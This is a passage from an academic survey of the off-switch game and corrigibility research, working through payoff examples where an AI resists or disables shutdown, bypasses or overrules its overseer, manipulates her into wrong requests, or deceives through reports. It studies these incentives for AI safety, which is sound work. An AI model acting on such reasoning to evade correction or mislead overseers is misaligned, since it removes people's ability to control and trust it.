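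Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a more drastic version. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot and a human share a payoff that only the human knows. In Carey's game, a risky option is worth either 2 or -50 with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. The human knows the risky option's value and tells the robot what to do. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it computes the -50 as +54 and takes the risky option whatever the human orders. This produces the loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no game yields more than 2, no strategy gives the human a positive expected payoff.

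Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that order too. Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown order. The human can now order the safe option and shut the robot down if it heads for the risky one. This yields a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route on which the shutdown button doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it and the expected loss returns. Taking this route is like acting directly in the off-switch game, since the human loses the last move in both cases.

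Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown works badly. If the reward is large, even the robots without the error shut down, and the game has a value of 0. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on. That works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

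One reply to the objection comes from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots with an inaccurate model of human preferences. A robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant things. The paper therefore advises designers to include too much in the model rather than too little, and finds that such a robot still produces more value than one that obeys every order. It also proposes that the robot simply obey for a trial period, check whether its model predicts the human's orders, and keep obeying for good if it doesn't. Carey's counterexample is a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order perfectly, so it passes the test, and then chooses the bad action each time.

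Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, such as a small module that engineers can verify and that the robot has no incentive to remove. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and puts safety into separate reward terms that take strict priority over the task, so deference no longer has to follow from the robot's uncertainty. The paper argues that no single reward total can meet all the standard requirements for accepting correction across a broad class of environments.

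Adam Gleave, introducing a post he wrote with Rachel Freedman, defends the original model by pointing out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, the researchers behind CIRL never believed it would ensure deference under Carey's assumptions. Both points are fair, but the objection still has force. Robots were supposed to be uncertain about human values because nobody can write those values down correctly. Neth argues that a correct prior over them is presumably just as hard to write, and that the robot's deference depends on that prior once the human's signals can mislead.

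### When asking costs something

The original game has no penalty for asking. If asking reduces the payoff by c, the robot asks only when c is less than Δ. In the illustration, it would accept a penalty of up to 2 for a faultless human's verdict, but no more than 0.05 if it were 99% sure that the action was good.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describe a household robot that asks whether to shut down before every small action, such as picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. It would never do anything its owner opposed, but it would be useless. An optimal robot asks less often, so it sometimes acts on a guess before the human has a chance to stop it.

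They connect the cost of asking to two other assumptions of the game, that it lasts one round and that the human is rational. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth -1 and the other +1. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it should comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better by staying on and proposing the second action. They fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the human still says "shut off", the robot can then infer that no other action is worth trying.

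As the game gets longer, the robot's plans become more complicated and the human misjudges them more often. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the robot ask only about small, simple steps, which a person can judge accurately. But this requires many more questions, which adds to the burden of oversight.

They answer their own objection by arguing that the failures may be mild. In their examples, a robot that disobeys a shutdown order usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. They suggest treating deference as a matter of degree and studying how much of it is enough to prevent catastrophe. But this depends on good estimates, as Gleave acknowledges by requiring that the robot's uncertainty be calibrated.

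Later models include the cost from the start. In Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, a warehouse robot and its human operator each have information the other lacks. The robot knows that its next grasp will topple a loaded rack, but not how much the operator minds. Asking costs 100, and going ahead costs a safety-minded operator 840. If the operator will act on the request, asking is better than going ahead whenever the probability that she is safety-minded exceeds 100/840, or about 12%.

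Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, also change the order of moves. At each step the AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee, because people can't watch every decision as it happens. The human can intervene only if the agent asks. The off-switch game is a single-round special case. Overman and Bayati prove that when the agent benefits from acting more autonomously, doing so can't make the human worse off, provided two conditions hold. Deferring must be a burden for the agent, and the game must have a shared "potential", a single quantity that rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's payoff when that player alone changes policy. Games with identical payoffs always have a potential.

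Overman and Bayati tested the idea in a grid world where the agent's fixed route crossed lava. The agent learned to ask near the lava, the simulated human learned to intervene there, and the pair completed the task without a safety violation. In a second test, where an AI agent used software tools, training reduced safety violations. A language model played the human in that test, so the result shows that two learning systems can coordinate on when to ask, but not how a tired or distracted person would respond.

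### Learning the answer without asking

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's verdict, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to act.

Suppose the robot in the illustration can also bypass the human and follow the other source, which is wrong with probability d. Bypassing yields 3 - 5d, while waiting yields 3 - 5e. The robot defers only if the human is at least as accurate as the source. If the source is perfect, any human error rate above zero makes the robot prefer the bypass.

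*Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, develops the objection for more capable systems. An AI that is unsure which of several sets of values is correct might accept shutdown because the humans know which one it is. But it could do better by avoiding shutdown, learning the answer from how people behave, and then pursuing the right values itself. If the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Designers can't easily fix this by making human behaviour uninformative to the AI, because the AI had a reason to defer to humans only if their behaviour reflects the correct values.

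Neth distinguishes learning what the human thinks from letting the human decide, which the original argument treats as the same thing. In his second hotel example, where Alice's answer has a 2% chance of being misleading, deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40. If Rob can hear her answer and then choose for himself, he gets 40, because he books regardless of what she says. The theorem about the value of information supports only this second arrangement, in which the AI decides after hearing the human's verdict, so the human no longer moves last.

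One reply is that a robot no longer needs to defer once it has correctly learned what people want. Arbital's entry agrees that designers could let an AI learn and act on its own if they could write a prior that led it from the evidence to the right values. Without such a prior, the AI may become confident in the wrong values and then have no reason to accept correction, which is the same problem Carey describes.

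Designers could also penalize the bypass, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a penalty for disabling the switch as a possible extension of their game. If the human errs 10% of the time and the other source is perfect, waiting yields 2.5 and the bypass yields 3, so any penalty above 0.5 makes the robot wait. But the robot's deference then depends on designers setting the penalty high enough, and its uncertainty about human values is no longer enough to explain why it waits.

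## The view that the human should instruct first and the AI obey

In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it expects the human's decision to serve their shared payoff better than its own guess. A robot that has a wrong prior, or that expects its overseer to decide badly, stops waiting. Some researchers therefore want an AI system to obey human correction whatever it believes. Under this view, the human gives an instruction and the AI carries it out without first judging whether it is wise.

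Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the usual name for this aim in *Corrigibility*. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible system must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report that they are broken. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it, so it may build other AI systems only if those are corrigible too.

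Soares and colleagues concluded that making the AI uncertain about its goal was not enough. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, and assume that they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The AI doesn't know what satisfies people, so it finds out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the mistake is in the rule it uses to learn about values, and the programmers' complaints don't change that rule.

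They also reject adding penalties for deception, because an AI that gains from misleading people would look for ways of doing so that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They would rather build a system that has no reason to resist.

### One request between two decisions

Obeying an instruction is of limited use if the AI can influence which instruction it gets. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) represents this problem as a sequence of the AI's first decision, the human's request, the AI's second decision, whether the system shuts down, and the human's payoff. The paper's example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot's first decision is how to steer the conversation, which may affect whether she asks it to stop. If she does, its second decision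 is whether to stop or to continue, for instance by opening a new chat window.

In this chain, the AI moves both before and after the human. The human sees the results of the AI's first decision before she makes her request, so the control test allows an instrumental control incentive on the request. The AI's second decision can only respond to the request. Soares and colleagues model the same sequence, in which an AI acts, programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again.

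Carey and Everitt treat the request as a chance node, so the human can follow any rule, including an irrational one. They also separate the AI's decision to stop from the shutdown itself. An AI may decide to stop but not shut down because helpers it created earlier keep running, and a person may shut it down whatever it decides.

They then define three conditions. Obedience means that

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

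Here H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the AI and all its helpers have shut down. The "do" means that we set the request ourselves, so the AI must shut down even in situations where this human would never have asked.

The human is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever her expected payoff, given what she can see, is lower with the AI running than with it off. A human who always requests shutdown is therefore vigilant, even if some of her requests are unnecessary. The AI must ensure that she is vigilant, so it can't trick or threaten her into leaving a harmful system on.

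Caution means that shutting the AI down has an expected payoff of at least 0 for the human, where 0 is a neutral outcome. Without this condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt call a policy "shutdown instructable" if it meets all three conditions, and prove that any such policy gives the human an expected payoff of at least 0. If she sees a situation where shutdown is better for her than letting the AI continue, she requests it because she is vigilant, and the AI complies because it is obedient. In every other situation, letting the AI continue is at least as good for her as shutdown. On average, then, she does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

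For example, suppose an overseer sees a routine report 80% of the time and an alarming report 20% of the time. Leaving the AI on is worth 2 to her after a routine report and -10 after an alarming one, and shutting it down is worth 0. If nobody ever stopped the AI, her average payoff would be 1.6 - 2 = -0.4. If she is vigilant and the AI is obedient, she gets 1.6 because she shuts it down after alarming reports. Now suppose the AI runs the local power grid, so that shutting it down is worth -12 to her. She leaves it on even after an alarming report, because -10 is better than -12. Her average payoff falls back to -0.4 because the AI is not cautious, even though it is still obedient and she is still vigilant.

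In the chatbot example, Carey and Everitt compare two policies. Under "respect and obey", the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user and does what she asks. Her expected payoff is 1/2, as it would be if, for example, she were equally likely to value the chatbot at +1 or -1 and got 0 when it was off. Under "manipulate and invert", the chatbot leads her to request the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she requests. The reversals cancel out, so the chatbot shuts down whenever she would be better off without it.

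These policies lead to different outcomes when the user's values change. If she comes to care only about whether the chatbot does what she asks, manipulate and invert gives her -1, while shutting the chatbot down would give her 0. Carey and Everitt prove more generally that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that doesn't undermine her vigilance. An AI that works out what she wants and acts on it without regard to her request gives her no such guarantee.

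These conditions still permit some manipulation. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would leave it on, because to her the cure outweighs the harm of the manipulation.

### Making the AI indifferent to the request

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He proposed making the AI indifferent to the outcome, so that it would have nothing to gain from interfering. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, this approach aims for an AI that wants the switch to keep working and wants neither to prevent nor to cause its use.

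A natural first attempt is to give the AI one payoff for its task if nobody presses the button and another for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this can go wrong in two ways. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI can do nothing about the button, discourage people from pressing it, or provoke them into pressing it. Interfering reduces its task payoff by 1 point, and its payoff for shutting down when asked is c.

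| First action | Chance of a press | Task payoff without a press | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Discourage the press | 10% | 9 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke the press | 90% | 9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, the AI does best by discouraging the press. If c is above 10.25, it does best by provoking one, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) argues that this second danger is not so serious and that designing AI systems to seek shutdown is a promising approach to safety. As the cost of interfering shrinks, both thresholds approach 10, the most the AI can get without a press. Soares and colleagues therefore suggest setting c to that amount, so that the AI gains nothing from either kind of interference.

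The general method, utility indifference, gives the AI a compensating reward that makes a shutdown request worth as much to it, on average, as no request. The human still sees the AI's first action and may react to it, so the arrow from the AI's first decision to her request remains. But the AI chooses that action as if no shutdown request could come, so it no longer has an instrumental control incentive on the request, even though it still moves before the human.

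An AI that plans as if shutdown will never happen has no reason to prepare for it. It may create helpers that ignore shutdown requests, or let a part of the shutdown mechanism break if that part has no other use. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference leads to appropriate shutdown behaviour only under strong assumptions, including that the AI can still obey no matter what it did earlier.

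A later variant, causal indifference, handles this better. The AI plans for both a world in which the request comes and one in which it doesn't, and ignores its effect on which one occurs. Because it prepares for both, it has a reason to stay able to shut down and to avoid creating helpers that can't be stopped.

Neither method ensures that the human is well informed. In an example from Carey and Everitt, an AI can manipulate its operator, who may then fail to request shutdown when she wants it. Manipulating her raises the AI's ordinary task reward, even without counting any effect on her request, so both kinds of indifferent AI manipulate her and then obey whatever she says. Her expected payoff is -1/4, compared with 0 from shutdown. Similarly, a chatbot might flatter a user because flattery makes for longer replies. The flattery might also make her less willing to end the conversation,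 although the chatbot gains nothing from that effect.

Carey and Everitt also propose maximising the task reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution, which avoids this problem by definition. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true payoff. Designers who could write down that payoff could build an AI to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the overseer, tools that detect lying, and training that favours small or reversible effects. However, their guarantee requires vigilance with probability 1, and they expect some existing methods to fall short.

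### Adding a request to the shutdown theorem

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) argues that the difficulty goes beyond any one way of combining payoffs. In his version of the shutdown problem, the goal is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his model, the AI can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley proves that if the AI prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will try to prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The proof assumes that the AI's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by backward induction, and that it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. He also shows that an AI discriminating enough to be useful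 will often have a preference one way or the other.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that nobody in this model has asked the AI to shut down. He adds a first step in which a human may ask for this, and the AI sees the request before deciding what to do about the button. He compares the AI to a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. We can't infer what the dog prefers after hearing the command from what it prefers without it.

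A request to shut down can matter in two ways. First, an AI that learns people want to stop it should think it more likely that carrying on would be disastrous. Second, an AI that cares about human preferences may object to tampering with the button after a request even if it wouldn't have objected before, which would make Thornley's assumption about tampering false. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that it is hard to build an AI that shuts down on request when a catastrophe is at stake.

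The first point holds only for some AIs. Suppose an AI shares the human's payoff and thinks an action has a 99.9% chance of being worth +5 and a 0.1% chance of being worth -1,000. The action is worth about 4 on average, so the AI would take it if nobody objected. If a human who is wrong one time in twenty then tells it to stop, the AI's probability of disaster rises to about 1.9%, the action's average value falls to about -14, and the AI stops. If the bad outcome were only -5, the average value would still be about 4.8 after the human's instruction, and the AI would go ahead. It would also go ahead if it gave the disaster no probability, or didn't count it as bad.

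Thorstad anticipates the reply that advanced AI systems will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. He thinks defenders of the theorem would have to argue for that separately. Thornley does argue that it would be hard to create an AI that always does what people want, and hard to train one to be averse to tampering with its button. Thorstad answers that an AI can fall well short of perfect alignment without being willing to cause a catastrophe after people have told it to stop. Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the original worry, but only for an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled.

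Thorstad's first point probably wouldn't reassure Soares and colleagues, who wanted a system that accepts correction when its beliefs are wrong. A request that works by changing the AI's beliefs works only if those beliefs are already reasonable. Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that any capable AI will resist shutdown more than it weakens the case for building in obedience as a safeguard.

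Thorstad also argues that one proposed safeguard sacrifices too much usefulness. Thornley proposes training AI systems to have no preference between histories of different lengths, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to choose at random between running for a shorter or a longer time, and to collect as many coins as they could either way. Thorstad points out that such an agent will pass up large gains. If stopping early yields 1 coin and continuing yields 100, it still stops early half the time and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, which is closer to the expected number of coins.

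Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the instruction a larger role. In their model, whether the human prefers shutdown depends on what she has said. They argue that the AI must put compliance with a shutdown instruction before any task, however valuable, because a finite bonus for compliance isn't enough. If the AI gets 100 for complying and 101 for evading shutdown, it evades shutdown. They concede that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from data on human choices. A strict priority on compliance also applies only once the instruction exists, so it wouldn't by itself stop an AI that moves earlier from discouraging the instruction. This is why the shutdown problem has more than one condition.

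### Robots that weigh their orders

Milli and colleagues question whether the AI should always obey, even when the human goes first. In the model of *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a human orders a robot to take an action at each step, and the robot sees the order and decides whether to follow it. The two share a payoff that only the human knows, and the human sometimes gives bad orders. The paper defines the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, which is looser than Carey and Everitt's definition, which requires shutdown with certainty. It defines the "autonomy advantage" as how much more the robot earns on average than it would by following every order.

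A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of 0, so a robot must sometimes disobey to gain an advantage. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, which uses each order as evidence about what the human wants, does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. The two do equally well only if the human is rational, in which case the best robot also obeys every order.

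With a less rational human, the eventual gain is larger, but the robot takes longer to reach it because the orders are less reliable evidence of what the human wants. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, even though nobody's values had changed, until it followed only the orders that were actually best.

Milli and colleagues don't recommend disobedience from the start. They show that a simpler robot, which acts on the preferences that best explain the orders so far, follows the first order whenever any other robot of this type would. It refuses that order only if no preferences in its model would make the order best, so it may refuse a sensible order if the model is incomplete. They conclude that designers should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that until then robots should err on the side of obedience.

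The human can also speak first without giving an order. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a message reporting some of her preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes she likes better. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate how much she would like a new recipe. They then play the off-switch game with the new recipe as the proposed action, so the human can move both before and after the robot.

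As in the original game, the robot always stays under a rational human's supervision. If she sometimes chooses wrongly because she can't distinguish between options she likes about equally, the robot stays under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about her preferences. A robot that reduces her preferences to a single best estimate won't defer, as the earlier formula for Δ implies. Benavoli and colleagues also find that she has no incentive to lie in her message.

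Their later paper adds that people sometimes can't compare two options at all. If the designers force a person to choose anyway, she may choose differently on different days, and the robot will treat this as irrationality. That weakens its reason to defer to her, although she has made no mistake.

A robot can also fail to follow an instruction by misreading it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which one she wants. Partway through, the first shape needs its next block at the side. The second needs one block at the side and another on top, in either order. The human wants the first shape, so she places a block at the side, a move that also fits the second shape.

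The robot assumes that she plays as if she were building alone. If she wanted the second shape, she would have chosen the side half the time, so her move is only twice as likely if she wants the first. If the robot gave the first shape a 25% probability before her move, it now gives it 40% and still builds the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac show that if the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, no move of hers can stop it from building that shape, however rational it takes her to be.

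Their solution is for the robot to assume that she chose her move to inform it. If she had wanted the second shape, she could have shown that by placing the block on top, so a block at the side indicates the first shape. The robot then builds the right shape whatever it believed at the start. They acknowledge earlier doubts about this approach, since it may be more sensitive to whether people actually choose their actions to inform the robot. But the example matters for anyone who wants the AI simply to obey, because an AI has to know what an instruction means before it can follow it.

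### The off-switch numbers with the human first

We now reverse the order of moves in the off-switch game and keep the earlier numbers, +5 with probability 0.6 and -5 with probability 0.4. The human first says "go" or "stop", and gives the wrong instruction with probability e. The AI then acts or switches itself off, and it is free to disobey.

| Human's error rate e | Chance of hearing "stop" | Chance that the action is good, given "stop" | What the AI does after "stop" |
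|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | obeys |
| 0.25 | 45% | 33% | obeys |
| 0.4 | 48% | 50% | indifferent |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | overrules |

The AI overrules a stop exactly when e is above 0.4, and in the AI-first order it bypasses the human at the same threshold. If she would allow the action, the AI acts whether it bypasses her or waits for her verdict. If she would stop it, bypassing yields U and waiting yields 0. Bypassing is therefore better exactly when U is positive on average in the cases where she would say stop. An AI that has already been told to stop faces the same comparison, because overruling her yields U and obeying yields 0.

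The proof holds for any payoffs and any pattern of errors, as long as the human would give the same answers in both orders and the AI has the same information about her and the action in both. Under those conditions, an AI that weighs instructions is no more deferential when she speaks first. An AI that would have disabled the switch will instead ignore the instruction.

The one difference arises when the error rate e is above 0.6. The AI then does best by doing the opposite of every instruction, which requires hearing the instruction first. At e = 0.8, this yields 2, compared with 1 from acting without asking. At e = 1, it yields 3, the same as obeying a human who is never wrong. So if the AI had an earlier move that could turn a human who is wrong 10% of the time into one who is always wrong, its payoff would rise from 2.5 to 3. This is the manipulate-and-invert policy again, and here the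 AI has a reason to adopt it even though it shares the human's payoff.

The order also matters if the AI learns something about the human along with her instruction. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to be careful (e = 0) or hurried (e = 0.5), and the AI finds out which only when it receives her instruction, perhaps because a hurried overseer gives no reasons.

If the AI moves first, it has to choose before it knows whether its overseer is careful or hurried. Waiting yields 3 with a careful overseer and 0.5 with a hurried one, or 1.75 on average, while acting directly yields 1. The AI therefore keeps the switch working and accepts every stop, including those from a hurried overseer.

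If the AI moves second, it obeys a careful overseer, for a payoff of 3. It overrules a hurried overseer's stops and so always acts, for a payoff of 1. The average is 2, so the shared payoff rises by 0.25 while deference falls. In 100 games, the AI is told to stop about 45 times and overrules the instruction 25 times. In 10 of those 25 cases, the overseer was right to stop it.

The gain depends on the AI recognising which overseer it has. If it unknowingly mistakes a careful overseer for a hurried one with probability m, it gets 1 instead of 3 in those cases, and its average payoff falls to 2 - m. Once m exceeds 0.25, the AI does worse than one that obeys every stop. This is the best argument from these numbers for the rule that Soares and colleagues want, because the AI can't detect this mistake from its own estimates.

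Even an AI that makes no such mistakes may leave the human worse off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) warns that a payoff function may not capture everything the human wants, so an AI that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff may still be a concern. In this example, overruling a stop adds 1 to the payoff on average. If being ignored harms the overseer by more than 1 each time, and the payoff leaves out that harm, she would be better off with the AI that moves first and waits.

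## The view that who knows what matters more than who moves first

An overseer who moves last may still lack the facts to decide well. In the original off-switch game, the human knows what the robot's proposed action is worth and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't, so the robot loses nothing by letting her choose. Real AI systems often know things their overseers don't, for example because they have read all of the code they propose to change. On one view, an AI's reason to defer depends mainly on who knows what, and less on who moves first.

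The most developed argument for this view is in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, where Garber, Subramani and colleagues keep the original game's moves but change what each side can see.

### When each side knows half

Payoffs are still shared, asking carries no penalty, the game lasts one round, and the human is rational. The game adds a state of the world that neither side necessarily knows in full. Each side gets its own observation of the state and chooses based on it. Garber and colleagues look for the best joint plan, which is the pair of decision rules with the highest expected payoff.

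In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. The AI has checked which type it is, but the human doesn't know. Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code merely fails on version 2.0. Not running the code is worth 0.

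| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth (3 - 5)/2 = -1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth (-1 + 5)/2 = 2. The four combinations are equally likely, so the pair earns (-1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

The best joint plan earns 7/4 on average. The AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and the human keeps the same rule as before. Legacy code then yields 3 on the old system and -1 on the new one, while modern code yields 0 on the old system and 5 on the new one. The AI therefore has a reason to bypass the human, even though it shares her payoff and she is perfectly rational.

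This is because her answer depends only on the version. If the AI asked about legacy code, she would stop it on version 1.0, where the code works, and let it proceed on version 2.0, where the code fails. She would be wrong every time, despite reasoning correctly from what she knows.

Under the best plan, the AI runs legacy code without asking, so the human can infer that any code it asks about is modern. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. The human can make this inference only if she knows the AI's rule.

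### Moving the knowledge without changing the moves

Now suppose the human can also see the code type. The AI's observation is then redundant, meaning that it adds no information about the state once we know what the human observed. Garber and colleagues prove that in such cases there is a best joint plan in which the AI always asks. Here the human allows legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0 and stops everything else, so the pair earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

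If instead the AI can also see the system version, the human's observation is redundant. The same theorem then implies that in at least one best joint plan, the AI never asks. Under that plan, it runs the code in the same two cases, and the pair again earns 2.

| Who knows what | Best average payoff | Who can decide everything without loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human knows the version, AI knows the code type | 1.75 | nobody |
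| Human knows both, AI knows the code type | 2 | the human |
| AI knows both, human knows the version | 2 | the AI |

The best evidence for this view is that the AI moves first in every row, yet it should ask about half its code in the first row, all of it in the second and none of it in the third. The theorem also applies when neither side knows the whole state, because it requires only that one side know everything relevant that the other knows.

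In the third case, the AI could also ask whenever the code is good and switch itself off whenever the code is bad, while the human approves every request. This plan earns 2 too. An observer would see the AI always ask permission and the human always grant it, although the AI is making every decision. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of who is in control.

The order of moves still has some effect. If the division of knowledge is the original one but the human speaks before the AI chooses, she says "go" on version 2.0 and "stop" on version 1.0. Her instruction reveals the version, so the AI now knows everything and can earn 2 instead of 1.75. To do so, it must disobey her, running legacy code when she says "stop" and refusing to run it when she says "go". If it had to obey, the pair could earn only 1.

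Garber and colleagues use an earlier theorem about games with shared payoffs to show that giving either side a more precise observation can't lower the payoff of the best joint plan. But the payoff also depends on who has the information, so the total amount isn't a good guide to it. In a simplified version of another of their examples, an action is worth 2 if two coins landed differently and -1 if they match. If the human sees one coin and the AI sees the other, the best plan earns 0.75. If the human learns only whether the coins match and the AI learns nothing, the pair earns 1, even though together they know less.

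### More information and less deference

Garber and colleagues prove by example that an AI does not always defer more when the human learns more or when the AI learns less, even though these extreme cases suggest that it should.

In a variant of the file-deletion game, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and the AI sees the code type.

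| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | -5 |
| Version 1.1 | -2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2. On version 2.0, she allows the code because it is worth 3 for either type. On the older versions, the code is worth an average of -0.5 for type A and -1 for type B, so she stops it whatever she believes about its type. Asking is therefore worth 3 in one case out of three, or 1 on average, for either type. Running the code without asking is worth an average of 2/3 for type A and 1/3 for type B, so the AI always asks, and the pair earns an average of 1.

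Now suppose she sees the full version number. She can collect the 3 from type B on version 1.1, which she previously had to give up to avoid the -5 on version 1.0. Her best plan is to allow code on versions 1.1 and 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0. This plan is right for type B on every version, so the AI asks and earns (0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 2. For type A, she now wrongly stops code worth 1 on version 1.0 and wrongly allows code worth -2 on version 1.1, so asking is worth only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for running the code without asking.

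The AI now runs type A without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and the AI asks about half of the code instead of all of it. The human could keep the AI asking about all of it by continuing to stop everything on the older versions, but the pair would then still earn only 1.

Reducing the AI's knowledge can have a similar effect. In another example, an AI may try to fix all the bugs in a codebase that belongs to a novice or an expert. The attempt always helps a novice. For an expert, it is worth -4 if there are few bugs, -1 if there are some and 2 if there are many. An AI that can tell the three levels apart asks unless there are many bugs. An AI that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few, because at the other two levels the attempt is worth 0.5 on average to an expert. The less informed AI therefore asks one time in three, and the better informed one asks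 two times in three.

Garber and colleagues also let the AI send a message before either side acts. In their example, the AI sees one of three situations and the human sees one of four. Without messages, the AI always asks, and the human approves only in the one of her situations where the action is good whatever the AI saw, for an average payoff of 7.5. With two possible messages, the AI can tell her which of its first two situations it faces, so she can approve more often. If it also asked in its third situation, it would have to reuse one of the messages, making that message less precise. In the proposed best plan, the AI therefore acts without asking in the third situation, which raises the average payoff to 9.75. With a third message, it could report everything it sees and go back to always asking.

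The published payoffs produce a tie, because the AI also averages 9.75 if it always asks and sends the same message in its second and third situations. The claim holds after a small correction, however. Raising the payoff by half for the case where both sides are in their third situation makes acting without asking strictly better with two messages, at 9.875, and leaves always asking best with no messages.

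In general, new information makes it possible to take the action in a different set of cases, and the best set may require the AI to ask more or to ask less. Garber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also prove that finding the best joint plan is computationally hard in general, so a real human and AI may not find it. But the version-number and bug examples work even if the human never treats a request as evidence about what the AI saw.

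### Actions, information and reports

The phrase "the human can see what the AI is doing" can describe three different diagrams, in which the human sees what the AI did, what it knew (such as the code type), or only a report it wrote. How useful the report is depends on the AI's reasons for writing it.

When the AI and the human share payoffs, the human can rely on the AI's report instead of seeing the information directly. If the AI in the file-deletion game can report "legacy" or "modern", it gains by telling the truth, and the human can then make every decision with an average payoff of 2. If the AI instead received a payoff of 1 whenever the code ran, it would report whatever got the code approved.

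Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive to deceive for causal games. The definition applies at an equilibrium and has three steps:

- The AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision if it has some worse rule that would have led her, once she responded as well as she could, to decide differently.
- It has an incentive to signal a fact if it has that incentive to influence her, but would have none if she could see the fact herself.
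- It has an incentive to deceive her about the fact if it has an incentive to signal it and she would decide differently on seeing it, while the AI kept to its rule.

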